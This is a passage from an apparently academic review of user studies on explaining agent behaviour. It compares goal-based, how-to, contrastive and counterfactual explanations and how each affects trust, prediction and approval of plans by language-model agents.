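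With only ten people for each method, the result for any single action is weak. The participants rated how useful an explanation would be for learning to make pancakes, so the ratings reflect its value as an instruction more than as a prediction of what the agent will do. Still, the experiment is evidence that the next step sometimes explains more than the goal. It doesn't show whether four steps would be better than one, or whether people want to hear the expected results.

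Winikoff and Sidorenko (2023), in *Evaluating a Mechanism for Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour*, found less support for explaining an action by what it makes possible. Their participants imagined a phone assistant that buys a bus ticket for someone who usually walks or cycles home. They rated and ranked five explanations made from four kinds of part:

- beliefs, such as that no bicycle was available
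- a preference for the fastest option
- the desire to let the user catch the bus
- a link from means to end, which was that the assistant had to buy a ticket so that the user could take the bus

People liked explanations that combined beliefs and the preference best. The odds that someone would favour an explanation were about 11 times as high when it included the preference, compared with 2.3 times for beliefs and 1.7 times for the desire. Including the link cut the odds by more than two-thirds. Winikoff and Sidorenko note that hardly anyone favoured links in an earlier study of 20 trainees, which Harbers, van den Bosch and Meyer describe in *Design and Evaluation of Explainable BDI Agents*.

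The link is the part most like a how-to explanation, so this result is weak evidence against such explanations. Only one of the five explanations contained a link, and that explanation was also the longest. Winikoff and Sidorenko therefore don't recommend leaving links out without further testing. More importantly, people already know that a bus passenger needs a ticket, so they learned nothing new from the link.

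Evidence from much larger samples supports naming the purpose. Gyevnar and colleagues asked 54 people to explain a car's behaviour in short animations of 14 traffic scenarios. For each scenario a participant saw, the researchers asked for a description, a purpose, an account of how the car "was influenced", and changes that would have made it act differently. Another 382 people then rated 986 of the explanations, not including the descriptions, on scales from 1 to 5.

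Raters scored explanations written for the purpose and influence prompts slightly higher for quality than those written for the counterfactual prompt, by about a tenth of a point. The more they thought an explanation mentioned the car's goals or intentions, the better and more trustworthy they found it. This perception mattered more than the prompt and was the strongest predictor of both ratings. Whether the writers had believed that the car drove itself made no difference.

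About 73% of the rated explanations combined at least two forms, and 38% of the plain descriptions used phrases that indicate a purpose, such as "waited to let". Ratings of purpose explanations varied widely. In the published examples for a car that stops for pedestrians after a turn, the highest-rated purpose explanation was that the car acted to obey traffic laws and protect the people crossing, which scored 4.8. Another, "It just followed the directions", scored 2.06.

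Naming the goal was of little use in the household robot survey because the user had set it, but the people who rated the driving explanations had watched the car without being told where it was going. Likewise, a list of steps should help someone who knows the goal but not how to achieve it.

None of the driving prompts was a request for a how-to explanation. The influence prompt contained the word "how", but it was about what led to the car's actions, not how the car would reach its destination.

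### Length and trust

An explanation can fail by giving only the agent's goal or by listing everything the agent was thinking. In a study by Winikoff and Sidorenko, the two explanations people liked least were the beliefs alone and the beliefs with the desire. The favourite was longer than either the preference or the beliefs alone. Winikoff and Sidorenko conclude that one-part explanations, which earlier researchers had often used, are too short. In the driving study, longer explanations also received higher ratings, perhaps because people who tried harder wrote more.

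A longer explanation helps only if the added detail is relevant. In the robot survey, a long list of the robot's current intentions scored 3.34, a full point lower than an explanation giving only the conditions that mattered. A how-to explanation includes such conditions when it states what each step requires, so their high rating indirectly supports stating them along with the actions.

Winikoff compared full and contrastive explanations with no explanation. He collected 161 responses and analysed 104, after excluding those from people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust. Participants read about a pancake robot and a search-and-rescue drone, with three scenarios for each.

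People given contrastive explanations trusted the systems more than people given full ones. Median trust out of 5 was 3.5 for the robot and 3.67 for the drone with contrastive explanations, 3.0 and 3.17 with full explanations, and 3.33 and 3.5 with no explanation. Winikoff reverses the two figures for full explanations when comparing them with no explanation, but they are the lowest in either order. The difference in trust between full explanations and none could have been due to chance. However, in two of the six scenarios, people given a full explanation were significantly less confident that the system had done the right thing than people given none.

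A longer explanation can give people more to doubt and make a simple decision look complicated. Winikoff suspects that explanations that are too long or complex lower confidence. His systems always behaved sensibly, so greater trust in them was appropriate. A study with faulty systems would be needed to show whether contrastive explanations help people trust the right agents or just make them more trusting.

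Trust and preference also diverged. When all the participants saw both kinds of explanation, they preferred the contrastive one in two scenarios and the full one in two others, with no clear preference in the rest. They preferred the full explanation in a scenario where a robot flipped a pancake. The foil was tossing the pancake instead of using a spatula, so the contrastive explanation left out that the pancake was ready to flip. It would not have answered anyone who wondered why the robot was flipping the pancake at all. Winikoff recommends letting users name the foil.

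### Predicting an agent and understanding it

Most of these results are opinions, but some researchers also test what people can do after reading an explanation.

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems*, Lim, Dey and Avrahami (2009) showed more than 200 people examples of a program's decisions with automatically generated explanations, then tested how well they understood the program. People who were told why the program had acted as it did understood it better and trusted it more. Explanations of why it had *not* done something else led to poorer understanding, though people still performed adequately.

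Their questions also included "what if", about what the program would do in another situation, and "how to", about how the user could get the program to do something, not about the program's own plan. Winikoff lists a similar question, "how to be?", among possible extensions of his work. It is about what would have to change for the agent to behave in a certain way. The answer would be a counterfactual.

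Gyevnar and colleagues describe an experiment by Celar and Byrne with a program that decides whether someone has drunk too much to drive. People were more satisfied with the counterfactual "if the person had drunk 3 units, they would be below the limit" than with a statement of what had put the person over the limit. Such counterfactuals also make people better at predicting a program's decisions. A single threshold separates the two outcomes here, so people can infer much of the rule from one well-chosen example. They would learn far less from one example of a car or a chef whose choices depend on other agents.

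*Explain Decisions, Not Just Predictions! An Evaluation Of AI Agent Transparency* (Heinrich, Keshavarzi and Arslan, 2026) compared descriptive, generative and causal explanations of agents trained by reinforcement learning. It found that the causal explanations weren't always faithful to the agent, and that people judged the explanations' usefulness differently for predicting what an agent would do and for understanding it. A how-to explanation could also be more useful for one than the other. Someone who has memorised "interact, right, down, interact" can predict the chef perfectly until his partner blocks the way. Understanding that he is delivering soup would let them make a reasonable guess about what he'll do next.

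A recent experiment with simulated traffic suggests the same, although it used a language model in place of human readers. In *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour*, Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues (2026) built a program in which one language model runs experiments in a driving simulator. It can remove a vehicle or change how one behaves, observe the results, and use them to write an explanation. With four of the five models they tried in this role, the explanations improved the evaluating model's predictions of a vehicle's goal by 23%, but its predictions of the vehicle's actions were about as good as with other methods. This suggests that knowing an agent's goal leaves much uncertain about how the agent will reach it, though people may not show the same pattern.

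### Plans shown before a language-model agent acts

Explanations of an action usually come after it, but a how-to explanation can come first, while there is still time to change the plan. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and a language-model agent that assisted with six simulated everyday tasks, including booking flights and making credit card payments. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan and then carried it out with software tools. The researchers varied how much people took part in planning and execution.

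People who took part could repair flawed plans and correct mistakes during execution, which improved the results of some tasks, but they sometimes made good plans worse. Taking part also required more mental effort and left people less confident in their decisions. Above all, they didn't learn when to trust the agent. He and colleagues suggest that plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong.

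This is the most direct evidence about how people use an agent's stated plan. But the experiment varied people's involvement and didn't compare a plan with a statement of the goal, a contrastive explanation or no explanation, so it can't show which of these would have led to better decisions.

The result also suggests that a plan should include believed transitions as well as actions. Suppose an agent proposes to search for flights, choose the cheapest and pay for it. These steps are reasonable, but if the agent has misread the date, each one will work and the traveller will still have the wrong ticket. Because the agent will carry out the plan itself, the traveller mainly has to judge whether it will have the right result. A believed transition such as "after this step, you will have a ticket for 3 March" would give her something specific to check. But He and colleagues didn't test this,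 and a wrong prediction in confident language might only make the plan more persuasive.

### Choosing a form

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues, drawing on an earlier survey, list four uses for explanations: justifying behaviour, finding and correcting faults, improving an agent, and learning from what it knows. These uses require different forms of explanation, and often a combination of forms.

A person working beside the chef needs the how-to explanation most, because she has to know which tile he will want next. The program should also tell her his goal, in case something blocks his route, and how likely he is to serve at all. If she knows his routine and he surprises her, a contrast with what she expected is shorter and more relevant. The program should ask her what she expected if it can't infer it.

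An engineer looking for a fault can start by checking which features affect the chef's choices. If the partner's position never does, the chef probably isn't taking the partner into account. She can use the how-to explanation to find the step where a plan goes wrong, and counterfactuals to find the point where the chef's behaviour changes.

Someone deciding whether to blame or excuse an agent needs to know its end, how its action contrasts with the other options it had, and why it preferred that action. They also need evidence of what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. A how-to sequence adds the means, which matter if the agent could have reached the same end with less harm.

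A person learning from the agent needs the how-to explanation with its conditions and tested effects. For example, she has to know that a pot must be finished before she scoops from it, and that walking away won't add onions to it. Someone who must approve a plan in advance needs the same information, especially for steps she can't undo. In a plan for booking a flight, the most useful line may be the one just before payment, which gives the date, destination and price.
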